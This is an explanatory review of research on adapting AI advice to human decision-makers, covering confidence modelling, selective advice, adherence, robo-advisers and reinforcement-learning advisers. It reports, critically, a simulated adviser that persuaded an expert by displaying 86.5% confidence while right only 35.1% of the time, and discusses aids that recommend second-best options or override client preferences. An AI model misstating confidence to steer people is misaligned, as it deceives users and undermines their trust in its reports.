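Mahmood and colleagues tried this with photographs of five easily identified objects, such as parachutes and golf balls, and five breeds of dog. To estimate confidence, they collected 4,644 classifications of 500 images and measured how often people agreed with the majority. A second model extended these estimates to the remaining training images. They then compared a standard AI with the "behaviour-aware" one in an experiment in which 130 people each classified 18 images.

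| Images | People alone | Standard AI alone | Behaviour-aware AI alone | People with standard AI | People with behaviour-aware AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 46% | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All | 66% | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

People did better with the AI that was less accurate overall. Its help with the dogs outweighed its mistakes about objects, because people could generally recognise the objects without help. However, 75% is only two percentage points above the standard AI's score alone, and the figures for people working alone come from the earlier pilot, which used different images.

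Mahmood and colleagues stopped training the models once accuracy reached 65%, because fully trained models would have been so accurate that people had little to add. With a nearly perfect model, there would also be no tradeoff between accuracy on dogs and accuracy on objects. The user model estimated confidence for each image but not for each user, so it represented the average person, and a veterinarian would have had the same AI as someone who had never owned a dog.

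Mahmood and colleagues' method weights cases by people's confidence rather than their accuracy. In simulations, it did better than a method that concentrated on the cases people get wrong, especially when people's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Someone who is wrong but certain will ignore good advice, so training the AI to help in such cases brings no benefit.

An AI trained this way has an obvious weakness. It makes mistakes where people know the answer, and a user who sees it call a parachute a golf ball may stop listening when it names a breed of dog. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, add this loss of trust to the model. When a person is confident, she follows her own judgment. When she is unsure, she follows the AI with probability

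*r* = 1 − (share of her confident cases in which the AI contradicts her)

Suppose she is right half the time when unsure. An AI that is right in 80% of those cases but contradicts 40% of her confident judgments gives a combined accuracy of 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. An AI that is right in 70% of those cases but contradicts 10% of her confident judgments gives the same accuracy, 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%. Amin and colleagues prove that a single model generally cannot be the best both at being right when she is unsure and at agreeing with her when she is confident, because improving it at one tends to make it worse at the other.

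They therefore train two models. One learns to imitate people's judgments when people are confident, and the other learns the correct answers when people are unsure. For each new case, the system shows the more confident model's answer, so it does not need information about the user's confidence. On the same set of photographs, simulated users reached 75.1% accuracy with this method, compared with 70.9% with a single behaviour-aware AI and 69.1% with a standard one.

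The simulated users followed the same trust rule that the design assumes, so the result does not show that real people would follow it. The two-model system was also more accurate on its own than the standard AI (82.6% against 69.9%), so some of the gain may come from better advice rather than better-preserved trust. Users who had the two-model system still did 7.5 points worse than the system alone.

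In this model, agreeing with confident people doesn't make their decisions worse, because they would have ignored a contradiction anyway. In practice, a doctor who is sure a patient has pneumonia might have reconsidered if the aid had disagreed.

### Deciding whether a disagreement is worth it

Advice that contradicts an expert takes up her time even if she rejects it. TeamRules, a method introduced in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022), takes this time into account. It learns if-then rules for a particular expert from her past decisions, her confidence in them and her record of accepting advice. It advises her only if one of its rules covers the case and it predicts at least a 50% chance that she will accept the advice.

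A later version, which Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, describe, replaces the fixed cut-off with an expected loss. If the system's recommendation *a* contradicts the expert's initial decision *h₀*, then

expected loss = *p* × L(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × L(*h₀*) + *α*

Here *p* is the chance that she accepts, L is the expected loss of each decision, and *α* is the penalty for the disagreement. Staying silent has an expected loss of L(*h₀*), so advice is worth giving only if *p* × [L(*h₀*) − L(*a*)] exceeds *α*.

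For a yes-or-no decision in which every error counts as a loss of 1, the condition becomes *p*(2*q* − 1) > *α*, where *q* is the chance that the AI is right when it disagrees. Suppose ten disagreements are as bad as one wrong decision, so *α* = 0.1. If the AI has an 80% chance of being right, it should disagree when the expert's chance of accepting is greater than one in six. If the AI has only a 60% chance of being right, the expert's chance of accepting must be greater than one in two.

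The chance that a user accepts advice depends partly on the confidence the system displays. Vodrahalli and colleagues adjusted the displayed confidence directly. TeamRules instead displays the share of training cases covered by a rule that the rule got right. To persuade a confident expert, it has to find a rule that was more accurate on the training cases it covers.

Wolczynski and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated heart specialist who is right about 90% of men and 60% of women, but is 97.5% confident about everyone. Although most of the patients are men, TeamRules gave 65% of its advice about women, using rules with strong records. When the patient was a woman, the specialist was nearly twice as likely to accept advice from TeamRules as from a standard adviser trained only for accuracy. A version of TeamRules that ignored the chance of acceptance also gave accurate advice about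 women, but the specialist accepted that advice less often.

In a second simulation, the penalty for missing heart disease was three times the penalty for a false alarm. With those penalties, diagnosing heart disease gives the lower expected loss whenever its probability is above 25%. TeamRules mostly recommended that the expert change "no disease" to "disease". When it contradicted her, it displayed an average confidence of 86.5% but was right only 35.1% of the time. Her errors rose by 17.6%, almost entirely through false alarms, but the total loss fell because she missed fewer cases of the disease.

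The calculation therefore achieved its purpose with a badly misleading number. A rule's record covers every case it applies to, including the many in which a competent expert agrees with it. The rule is wrong far more often when she disagrees. A system could honestly tell her that there is about a 35% chance of disease and that this is high enough to act on, but she might be less likely to accept it.

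How much experts gain from selective advice depends on how well they judge advice. Wolczynski and colleagues simulated people deciding on loan applications, with no penalty for disagreements. For people who accepted advice exactly where their own judgment was weak, advice on every case cut the error rate from 22.9% to 10.0%, slightly better than the 11.1% with selective advice from TeamRules. For people who judged advice less well, constant advice raised the error rate from 22.9% to 24.1%, while TeamRules lowered it to 21.1%. For people who accepted advice only where they were already right, constant advice raised the error rate from 22.0% to 41.2%, while TeamRules learned to give no advice, which left the rate unchanged.

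TeamRules comes closer to modelling an individual than the methods that Vodrahalli, Mahmood and their colleagues tested on real people, but its results come from simulated experts whose behaviour follows patterns from earlier experiments. A real expert would have to work through practice cases, state her confidence in each and respond to advice before the system could estimate *p*. In the 2024 simulations, the benefits shrank as errors in the estimate of *p* grew, although TeamRules still avoided most of the harm that other advisers caused.

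### Plans that people follow only in part

A good plan can become a bad one if the person follows only part of it. Suppose a doctor's usual treatment has a value of 60. An AI recommends a two-step alternative worth 100 if she completes both steps, but 0 if she starts it and then returns to her usual practice. If she follows each recommendation with probability 0.5, the expected value is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 100) = 55, which is lower than the 60 her patients would get if the AI gave no advice. The AI should recommend the alternative only if her probability of following each step is above 0.6.

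Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, develop a general method for problems like this. They describe what a person actually does as a mixture of the recommended plan and her usual practice:

actual behaviour = *θ* × recommended plan + (1 − *θ*) × usual practice

The adherence level *θ* is a number between 0 and 1. The method looks for the recommendations that lead to the best results at a given *θ*, which can differ from those that would be best if the person always complied. As *θ* changes, the best recommendation stays the same over a range and then switches, as it does at 60% in the doctor's case. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that even rare departures from a plan designed for full compliance can make the results arbitrarily worse than following the plan fully or keeping to the usual practice. A system that knows *θ* and the usual practice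 can always do at least as well as that practice by recommending it.

The method can be used without knowing why people depart from the advice, but the reason affects whether a departure is an error. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a 2020 field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, reducing profitability by 5.8%. The overrides raised profits on products in a growth stage and lowered them on products in decline. The merchants may have known things about newer products that the tool could not learn from limited sales data. A system that treated every override as an error would discard any such knowledge.

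### A field experiment in Alibaba's warehouses

Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, tested the idea in the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. An algorithm designed to fill boxes efficiently told workers which items to pack, in what order and in which box. Workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing. Van Mieghem and colleagues identify two main causes. Sometimes workers had better information, such as knowing they could fold an item to fit a smaller box. At other times the instructions were complicated to carry out, and using a larger box saved effort.

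The new system predicted the chance that a worker would depart from the recommended box, and changed the recommendation when that chance was above 50%. Van Mieghem and colleagues randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the original one. For packages above the 50% threshold, workers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time under the new algorithm, compared with 29.5% under the original. The average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%.

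This is stronger evidence than a simulation because it comes from workers doing their ordinary jobs and because random assignment makes the two groups of orders comparable. The improvement was modest, though. Workers still switched to a larger box for almost a quarter of the targeted packages. The time saving applies only to the targeted packages, so the saving across all orders was smaller.

The warehouse is also an easy setting for this approach. Workers make the same kind of decision many times, and the company can measure the result in seconds. An instruction to use a certain box is not a claim about the world, so the system can change it without misstating its confidence. But a medical aid that recommends a second-best drug because the doctor is more likely to prescribe it would mislead her if she takes the recommendation to mean that the drug is the best treatment.

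### Asking a biased client less often

A user's biases can also distort the information that a system relies on. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) presents a mathematical model of this problem for a robo-adviser, an automated service that manages a client's investments. In the model, the service makes the trades itself, so the client influences them mainly by reporting her attitude to risk. Trend-chasing biases these reports. She understates her aversion to risk after the market has done unexpectedly well and overstates it after a fall.

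The system in the model reduces the distortion by asking the client less often, rather than by correcting each answer for the recent state of the market. Over a longer period, good and bad returns partly cancel out, so they have less effect on what she reports. But if the system waits too long, it may miss a real change, such as a loss of income. Capponi and colleagues show that, for a given strength of bias, one frequency of contact minimises the gap between the client's true aversion to risk and the system's estimate. The system should ask less often if her bias is stronger, and more often if her circumstances change quickly.

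Real services already had rules with a similar effect. Capponi and colleagues quote the guidelines of Wealthfront, an American robo-adviser, which let clients change their risk score at most once a month. Wealthfront encouraged anyone who attempted more than three changes in a year to try another investment manager.

The model also raises the question of when a service should go against a client's wishes. Clients tend to want fewer stocks in a recession, but according to research that Capponi and colleagues cite, that is when stocks offer a better return for the risk. Capponi and colleagues measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the portfolio's volatility. Cutting the proportion of stocks in a recession lowers this ratio by more than an equal increase would raise it, so they suggest keeping the portfolio's proportions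 fixed throughout the business cycle.

Whether that serves the client depends on what she wants. In the model, her true risk aversion rises in a recession, apart from any exaggeration in what she reports. So a service that keeps her fully invested would improve her Sharpe ratio by overriding a real preference as well as a bias.

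## Deciding when to advise and how much help to give

An adviser can keep its recommendation and stated confidence the same and change only how it delivers them. It might show the recommendation before or after the user decides, give its reasons without the recommendation, or stay silent. An adaptive policy is a rule for making this choice based on the state of the user, the task and the AI.

Suppose that without advice, a doctor reads a certain kind of scan correctly 70% of the time. When shown the AI's answers, she adopts them on half of these scans, whether or not they are right. If the AI is right on 60% of the scans, showing its answers lowers her accuracy to 65%. If it is right on 90%, her accuracy rises to 80%. The system therefore has to estimate how likely it is to be right on a case and how well this user would do with and without its help. A system that withholds a correct warning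 can hurt a patient even though it misstates nothing.

### Predicting when advice will help

The simplest policy decides only whether to give advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, trained one for estimating the risk that a defendant will break the terms of pretrial release, a task that American judges face. In their experiment, 1,096 online workers each read descriptions of 50 defendants and estimated the risk in steps of ten percentage points. After each estimate, the system decided whether to show a risk-assessment algorithm's prediction. Participants who saw the prediction could revise their estimate.

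Noti and Chen built the policy from 6,250 estimates that 250 people had made in an earlier experiment. They labelled each estimate by whether the algorithm had come closer to the outcome than the person, and trained a model to predict that label from the defendant's description, the algorithm's prediction and the person's own estimate. They compared the policy with four alternatives. The quadratic score in the table is 1 minus the squared difference between the final estimate and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 otherwise. Timing is right when the system shows a prediction that is closer to the outcome than the participant's estimate, or withholds one that is not.

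| When participants saw the algorithm's prediction | Timing right | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.719 |
| On random cases | 58.4% | 0.755 |
| Always | 42.0% | 0.770 |
| When the policy expected it to help | 74.1% | 0.781 |
| Exactly when it was closer to the truth | 100% | 0.825 |

The learned policy did significantly better than constant advice, but it achieved only a fifth of the improvement that perfect timing would have brought. It was right about whether to advise 74.1% of the time, but never advising would have been right 62.5% of the time, because the participants who used the policy made first estimates at least as good as the algorithm's that often.

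The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, higher than people with the learned policy. People did beat it on a second measure, the linear score, which subtracts the gap itself instead of its square. But the linear score rewards extreme guesses. Someone who correctly believes that a defendant's risk is 30% will score better on average by answering 0%. Participants with the learned policy answered 0% in 11% of cases, while those who always saw the algorithm's prediction almost never did, so some of their advantage over the algorithm may come from these extreme answers.

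The learned policy also led people to make fewer false alarms but miss more violations. If an estimate above 30% counts as "high risk", participants wrongly rated 22.9% of the defendants who kept to their release terms as high risk, compared with 38.0% under constant advice. They failed to rate 51.4% of those who broke the terms as high risk, compared with 41.8%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how a court weighs needless detention against the harm of a wrongful release.

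Participants adopted the algorithm's exact figure 73.5% of the time when the policy showed it selectively, compared with 30.5% when they always saw it. This may be partly because people value advice more when it is rare. Among participants who received advice at random, those who got less of it tended to accept it more often (a correlation of −0.23).

This policy hardly models the user. The only information it uses about her is the estimate she has just made, so it would treat a careful expert and a lucky guesser the same way if they gave the same number.

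### Estimating the person's chance of being right

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, estimated how likely each individual was to be right on each case. Their participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from age, education, occupation, marital status and working hours. The system built its user model in four steps:

1. The participant decides 20 cases alone.
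2. The system fits a simple set of if-then rules to those decisions.
3. The participant corrects any rules that do not match how she thinks.
4. For each new case, the system finds the ten most similar cases with known answers, uses the rules to predict what she would have said about them, and checks how often she would have been right.

The more similar an old case is, the more it counts. A case at distance *d* from the new one has weight *w* = 2/(2 + *d*), and the estimate is the average over the ten cases of

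*w* × (1 if she would be right, 0 if wrong) + (1 − *w*) × 0.5

An identical case therefore contributes 1 or 0. A case at distance 2 contributes 0.75 or 0.25, and a very distant one contributes about 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

In a test with 30 people, the rules correctly predicted 80.7% of their decisions on 20 new cases. The estimated chances of being right had a correlation of 0.48 with the participants' actual accuracy. Participants' own confidence had no significant relation to whether they were right.

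The estimate for the person matters most when only the person or only the AI has the right answer. Choosing between them at random would be correct half the time. A rule that trusted the AI whenever its confidence was above 70% chose correctly in 66.7% of these cases, and comparing the AI's confidence with the estimate for the person raised this to 76.4%. Using the AI's confidence alone therefore gained about 17 percentage points over chance, and modelling the person added about 10 more.

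Ma and colleagues then tried three ways of using the comparison in an experiment with 293 people. The first showed both the participant's and the AI's chances of being right. The second asked for the participant's own decision first if she was more likely than the AI to be right, and otherwise showed the AI's recommendation immediately. The third always showed the AI's explanation but hid its recommendation if the participant was more likely to be right. All three led to more appropriate reliance than showing the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong, and they improved joint accuracy. The conditions favoured these methods, because Ma and colleagues had picked cases on which the AI was 70% accurate, about the same as people working alone.

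Comparing two chances of being right can also backfire, even when both are accurate. Suppose a doctor and an AI assess the same 350 patients:

- For 270 patients, both are 90% sure that there is a clot, and both are right.
- For 30, the doctor is 90% sure that there is a clot and the AI is 60% sure that there is not. The AI is right.
- For another 30, the AI is 90% sure that there is a clot and the doctor is 60% sure that there is not. The doctor is right.
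- For the last 20, both are 60% sure that there is no clot, and both are wrong.

Suppose a person and an AI are both perfectly calibrated, and each makes 50 mistakes alone. A system that always follows the more confident of the two can make 80. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning calibrated predictions into a decision will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless it in effect always defers to the same one. A policy can avoid this only by using further information, such as a record of who was right when the two disagreed.

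### Learning what suits one person

An adviser may have no past decisions to learn from when it meets a new user. Modiste, a tool that Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, starts without any and learns while the person works. It treats the choice as a contextual bandit, a problem named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines and must find out by playing which one pays best. Each form of support is a machine, and the "context" is the case at hand. For a person *h*, a case *x* and a form of support *A*, Modiste estimates the expected error

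*r*(*x*, *A*; *h*) = average loss when *h* decides *x* with support *A*

The system uses these estimates to choose the support, then records whether the decision was right and updates the estimates. The main difficulty is that it has to try forms of support that may turn out to be bad. If it used only what had worked best so far, it might keep giving explanations to a doctor who did well with them but would have done better without them.

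This method makes few assumptions about the person, but it needs a lot of data. If someone is right 70% of the time with one form of support and 80% with another, a conventional statistical test would need roughly 300 cases of each to distinguish them reliably. Modiste can reduce this number by assuming that similar cases call for similar support. It also needs the right answer soon after each decision, which a hospital often cannot provide.

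### An adviser trained by reinforcement learning

Pooling data from many people reduces the burden on each new user. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) does this with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. "Offline" means the system learns from data researchers have already collected, so it does not experiment on people who rely on it.

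Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. One fictional person, Daniel, wants to become more flexible and lose weight, and the options are pilates, tai chi and yoga, or running, dancing and rope skipping. In each question, one of four concepts decides the answer: the intensity of the exercise, the person's goal, a medical condition or safety. The simulated AI sometimes recommended the worse set and gave a true but unhelpful reason, for example that running would let Daniel exercise as intensely as he could.

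The system could give four types of help:

- no help
- an explanation without a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation on demand

It chose between them by looking up the current state, which had five parts. A later manuscript, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024), defines each part exactly.

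| Part of the state | Possible values | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Need for Cognition | Low or high | Four questionnaire items |
| Concept | Intensity, goal, condition or safety | The question |
| AI uncertainty | Low or high | Whether the AI's answer is actually right |
| Skill on this concept | Below or above 60% | The user's accuracy on it so far |
| Knowledge at the start | Below or above 50% | Three opening questions without help |

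One part has four values and the other four have two each, which makes 4 × 2⁴ = 64 states.

The reward for each piece of help combines two results:

*r* = (1 − *λ*) × *p* + *λ* × *d*

Here *p* is 1 if the participant answers the current question correctly. The value *d* measures learning and is 1 if she later answers a test question on the same concept correctly without help. Setting *λ* = 0 rewards only accuracy, and *λ* = 1 rewards only learning.

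Buçinca and colleagues collected data from 142 people, each of whom answered 24 questions with randomly assigned types of help and nine without any. They then used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with one value, Q(*s*, *a*), for every state *s* and type of help *a*. The value estimates how much reward will follow. After each question in the data, the method moves the value a little towards what happened:

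Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*r* + *γ* × max Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

The step size *α* sets how far the value moves, *s′* is the state at the next question, and the maximum is over the types of help *a′* available in that state. The discount factor *γ* sets how much future rewards count. After 200 passes through the data, the policy chooses the type of help with the highest value in each state.

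For the accuracy policy, Buçinca and colleagues set *γ* to 0, so later questions don't affect the update. If the value for "explanation only" in some state is 0.60 and *α* is 0.1, a correct answer raises it to 0.64 and a wrong answer lowers it to 0.54. Over time, the table therefore records roughly how often people in each state were right with each type of help. The learning policy used *γ* = 0.99, so later questions did affect its values.

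The table had 256 entries, one for each combination of 64 states and four types of help. The 142 people supplied 3,408 answers, an average of only about 13 per entry. With 13 answers, an observed accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Many entries could therefore be wrong, so the policies needed testing on new people.

### Effects on accuracy and learning

The first test, with 316 people, compared the accuracy policy and the learning policy with a standard design that always showed a recommendation and an explanation. Each participant answered 21 questions with help, and the AI was right on 71.4% of them. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by Need for Cognition and gave each group its own version of the policies. In both groups, the accuracy policy led to significantly more correct answers than the standard design. People high in Need for Cognition answered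 75% correctly, compared with 59% for people alone. They beat the AI's accuracy by just under four percentage points and so achieved complementarity, which people low in Need for Cognition did not.

The second experiment had 964 participants and added three more designs: explanations only, help chosen at random, and a policy rewarded equally for accuracy and learning. The AI was right 73.3% of the time. The accuracy policy again beat the standard design, as well as explanations only and random help. This time, people low in Need for Cognition achieved complementarity, with 77% accuracy. The gain in accuracy was therefore consistent across the two experiments, but a different group outperformed the AI in each.

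Learning, measured by tests taken without help before and after the main questions, was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people low in Need for Cognition learned more under the learning policy than under the accuracy policy (*p* = 0.02). However, the learning policy was no better than always showing a recommendation and explanation (estimated difference of 0.06 standard deviations, confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.48). People high in Need for Cognition learned about the same under every policy. In the second experiment, the learning policy had no significant advantage in either group.

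Buçinca and colleagues offer several reasons for the weak result. The second experiment had more test questions but fewer practice questions, which gave people less chance to learn. The explanations stated facts about exercise, such as that pilates improves flexibility, but did not teach participants how to weigh a person's goals against their preferences. The system also had few good options, because researchers had evidence of improved learning for only one type of help, explanation without a recommendation.

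In the second experiment, people low in Need for Cognition learned more when they always got explanations alone than when they got recommendations as well, but they also over-relied on the AI more. They may have thought about the AI's misleading reasons and found them convincing. Designers who want a system to teach its users may therefore have to accept more mistakes while those users learn.

### How much the user model contributed

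Most of the gain in accuracy probably came from having information about when the AI was wrong. The accuracy policy mostly showed the AI's recommendation or explanation when the AI was right, and mostly withheld help when it was wrong. The "AI uncertainty" part of the state came from the answer key, which no real system has. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but say it kept other factors from confusing the results.

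A system could do this without knowing anything about its user, by showing the recommendation only when the AI is right. A participant who follows every recommendation she sees, and is right 59% of the time on the remaining questions, will score 71.4% + 28.6% × 59% = 88%. That is far above the 75% that people achieved with the personalised policy.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether Need for Cognition had shaped the policies. They randomly split participants into two groups 1,000 times, trained new policies each time, and measured how much the two groups' policies differed. For learning, the difference between the policies for low and high Need for Cognition was larger than almost all of the differences from random splits (*p* = 0.002), but for accuracy it was not clearly larger (*p* = 0.10).

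Even the visible difference between the accuracy policies was smaller in practice than it looked. When the AI was wrong, the policy for people high in Need for Cognition withheld help, while the policy for people low in it sometimes offered help on demand. But people in the low group clicked the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the high group, so offering them help on demand was close to offering none.

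The second experiment of Swaroop and colleagues is a better test of personalisation, because some participants received the policy meant for the other group. Two probe questions classified 526 people as over-reliers or not, and the system then used one of four policies. The over-reliers' policy showed the AI's recommendation before they answered, but gave no help when the AI was "uncertain", which here too meant that its answer was wrong. The others' policy always gave them a recommendation, normally before they answered. It included the wrong recommendations on the theory that careful people could spot the error and use what they learned from checking.

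The table shows participants' average score minus the AI's own, in percentage points. A second-best answer earned half credit.

| Policy | Over-reliers | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own group's | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| The other group's | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| Recommendation always first | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Random help | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Over-reliers did significantly better with their own policy than with any alternative. Scores did not differ significantly between policies for the others, or for everyone together. The personalised policy slowed the others to 51 seconds per puzzle, compared with 40 under the over-reliers' policy.

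Judging by these figures, the system might have done just as well without classifying anyone. The results in the table imply that giving everyone the over-reliers' policy would have produced an average of about +6, compared with +4 for the personalised policy, though the difference is too uncertain to show that a single policy is better. Still, if a system can detect when its advice is wrong, withholding that advice from everyone is an obvious alternative to predicting who would follow it.

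A user model becomes more useful when the system cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. Suppose an AI is right on only half of its low-confidence cases, and two doctors would each get 55% of those cases right on their own. The first always accepts the AI's advice, so advice lowers her accuracy to 50%. When the second disagrees with the AI, he switches to its answer 80% of the time if it is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. If his errors are independent of the AI's, advice raises his accuracy to 67.5%. The system should advise only the second doctor, but to do that it must be able to tell the two apart. Neither experiment tested this, because the simulated uncertainty was never wrong.

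### Designing around measured responses

A designer can also measure how people respond to each level of AI confidence without working out why they respond that way. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed this approach for yes-or-no decisions such as whether a statement is true. Their method relies on a single curve, V(*x*), the probability that a person decides correctly after a calibrated AI tells her that the chance of "true" is *x*. V already includes the effects of any bias, inattention or private knowledge on her accuracy.

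The system can also decide without her. If it answers "true" when *x* is above one half and "false" when it is below, it will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. For each case, it chooses the best of the three:

W(*x*) = max{V(*x*), *x*, 1 − *x*}

If the AI gives a statement a 95% chance of being true, but people who see that figure are right only 88% of the time, the AI should decide alone. If it gives another statement a 60% chance and people who see that figure are right 70% of the time, it should pass the decision to a person.

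Agarwal and colleagues first estimated V by having online participants check 30 statements each while seeing GPT-4o's assessment. They used V to predict how accurate five policies would be, then tested the predictions in a second stage of the experiment. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. A designer can therefore use the method to compare policies without testing each one on people.

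When the AI was confident, people would have done better by following it. The best policy therefore left those cases to the AI and gave people the uncertain ones, together with the AI's assessment. But its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of giving people the uncertain cases without the assessment. Once the cases were divided this way, advice added almost nothing, because when the AI is uncertain, its assessment contains little useful information.

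When a person had to make every decision, by contrast, showing the AI's assessment was significantly better than hiding it. A three-level signal, such as "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", did about as well as the exact figure. People put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, but the effect was too small to justify hiding the assessment.

A 2023 study of radiologists, also involving Agarwal and Moehring, reached a similar conclusion about dividing the work. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), the best arrangement gives each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance, unless radiologists can learn to use the AI's predictions better. The two studies disagree about the cause. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, whereas the fact-checkers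 gave them about the right weight but trusted their own judgment too much. An adviser that tried to correct the fact-checkers by making the AI seem more impressive would not be addressing their overconfidence.

The curve V in the fact-checking study describes the average participant. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a designer could estimate a separate V for each type of person or case and use it to build a personalised policy. Comparing these curves would show directly whether two groups need different treatment, but each new group would need its own data.

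The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she sees, not on how the system words it. It also leaves out designs that ask for her judgment first, like Noti and Chen's. For the fact-checking task, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that such designs would add a negligible amount if the AI can decide some cases alone.

### When the AI is usually right

In most of these experiments, the researchers set up the assistant to be right about 70% of the time. When an AI is more accurate, there is less to gain from withholding its advice. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time, and her errors are independent of the AI's. The table shows the share of cases in which only one of them is right.

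| AI accuracy | Only the doctor is right | Only the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 6 + 8 = 14% |
| 98% | 1.6% | 19.6% |

With the less accurate AI, a doctor who accepts every recommendation can lose up to 24 percentage points of accuracy on the cases where only she was right, so a policy that withholds wrong advice can prevent a large loss. With the more accurate AI, she can lose at most 1.6 points through over-reliance but would lose almost 10 by rejecting half of its valid corrections. Under-reliance is then the more harmful bias, and withholding advice cannot correct it.

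If the doctor and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, there is even less to gain. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who mistakenly treat the AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know. A doctor who suspects a clot because of a shadow on the scan may become far more certain when the AI agrees, even though the AI is reacting to the same shadow. In their model, the AI's capability and the amount of shared information determine whether its advice improves or worsens her decisions, and whether the AI should decide alone.

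Agarwal and colleagues estimated how a better AI would change their results. They kept their measured curve V and replaced GPT-4o's assessments with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best policy still gave people some of the statements, but far fewer than before, and its estimated accuracy was only negligibly higher than that of letting the AI decide everything. The calculation used no new participants, so it assumes that people respond to a given probability in the same way whichever model produced it.

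An AI with high average accuracy can still do worse than people on some cases, as Jain and colleagues found with the sentences where their AI rater was least confident. A system could route such cases to a person, but this mainly requires information about where the system itself is weak. A model of each individual would help it select the right person, for example if one radiologist is much better than her colleagues at a rare type of scan.

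The case for modelling the user is different when the aim is to teach. Buçinca and colleagues' learning policies chose much the same help whether the AI was right or wrong, and how well people do without help still matters if they may have to work without the AI. But Noti and Chen's results give some reason for caution. As their participants gained experience with selective advice, their first estimates increasingly matched or beat the algorithm's, but came only slightly closer to what the defendants did.

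## Using explanations, pauses and questions to counter a bias

An adviser can also try to change how the user thinks about a case. It can add reasons for or against its recommendation, make the user wait before deciding, ask a question, or change which case comes next. For example, it can tell a doctor that a clot is 85% likely and then mention another condition that would explain the symptoms.

Explanations, pauses and questions are useful only if they make the user better at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose a warning lowers a doctor's over-reliance rate from 40% to 30% but raises her under-reliance rate from 25% to 35%. She has become more sceptical of all advice, and the sum of the two rates is still 65%. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore track this sum, which they call total inappropriate reliance.

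### Explanations that depend on trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tested their adviser on laypeople and doctors. It argued for its recommendation when the user's trust was low and against it when trust was high. The laypeople, who all had degrees, answered two-option science questions and got 67% right alone. The doctors chose between four diagnoses and got 74% right alone. The AI was right 71% of the time in its calibrated version and 64% in its overconfident one.

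OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each possible answer, whether or not the answer was correct. In one case, a seven-year-old had a sore throat and a changed voice, and the AI correctly recommended the diagnosis of laryngitis. The supporting explanation was that a hoarse voice is a typical sign of laryngitis. The counter-explanation was that the pain was in the right tonsil, which might suggest tonsillitis.

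The table compares participants who received these explanations with participants who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The ranges cover the doctors and the laypeople using each version of the AI, and include only cases where the participant at first disagreed with the AI.

| Trust | Added help | Main error | Total inappropriate reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or lower | Reasons for the recommendation | Under-reliance down 13–31% | Down 9–38% | Up 10–19% |
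| Above 8 | Reasons against it | Over-reliance down 10–23% | Down 19–36% | Up 8–20% |

The total fell, so people were not simply becoming more trusting or more sceptical. In another experiment with the calibrated AI, participants who received both kinds of explanation, chosen according to their trust, did better overall than those who received only one kind.

Showing explanations on every case worked less well. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none. With the overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse when they always saw counter-explanations than when they never did. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see supporting explanations see so many misleading ones that they stop believing the explanations. The same kind of text could help or harm depending on when it appeared, which is good evidence for adapting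 to the user.

The evidence comes from few people, however. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors, and some of them never reported very low or very high trust. When Srinivasan and Thomason calculated error rates person by person, most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough cases to count. The comparison may also be uneven, because explanations can raise trust, and people who still report low trust after several of them may be unusually hard to persuade. Asking people to rate their trust does not seem to have changed their behaviour much, since a group that gave no ratings reached 60.2% accuracy, compared with 61.9% for a group that gave them.

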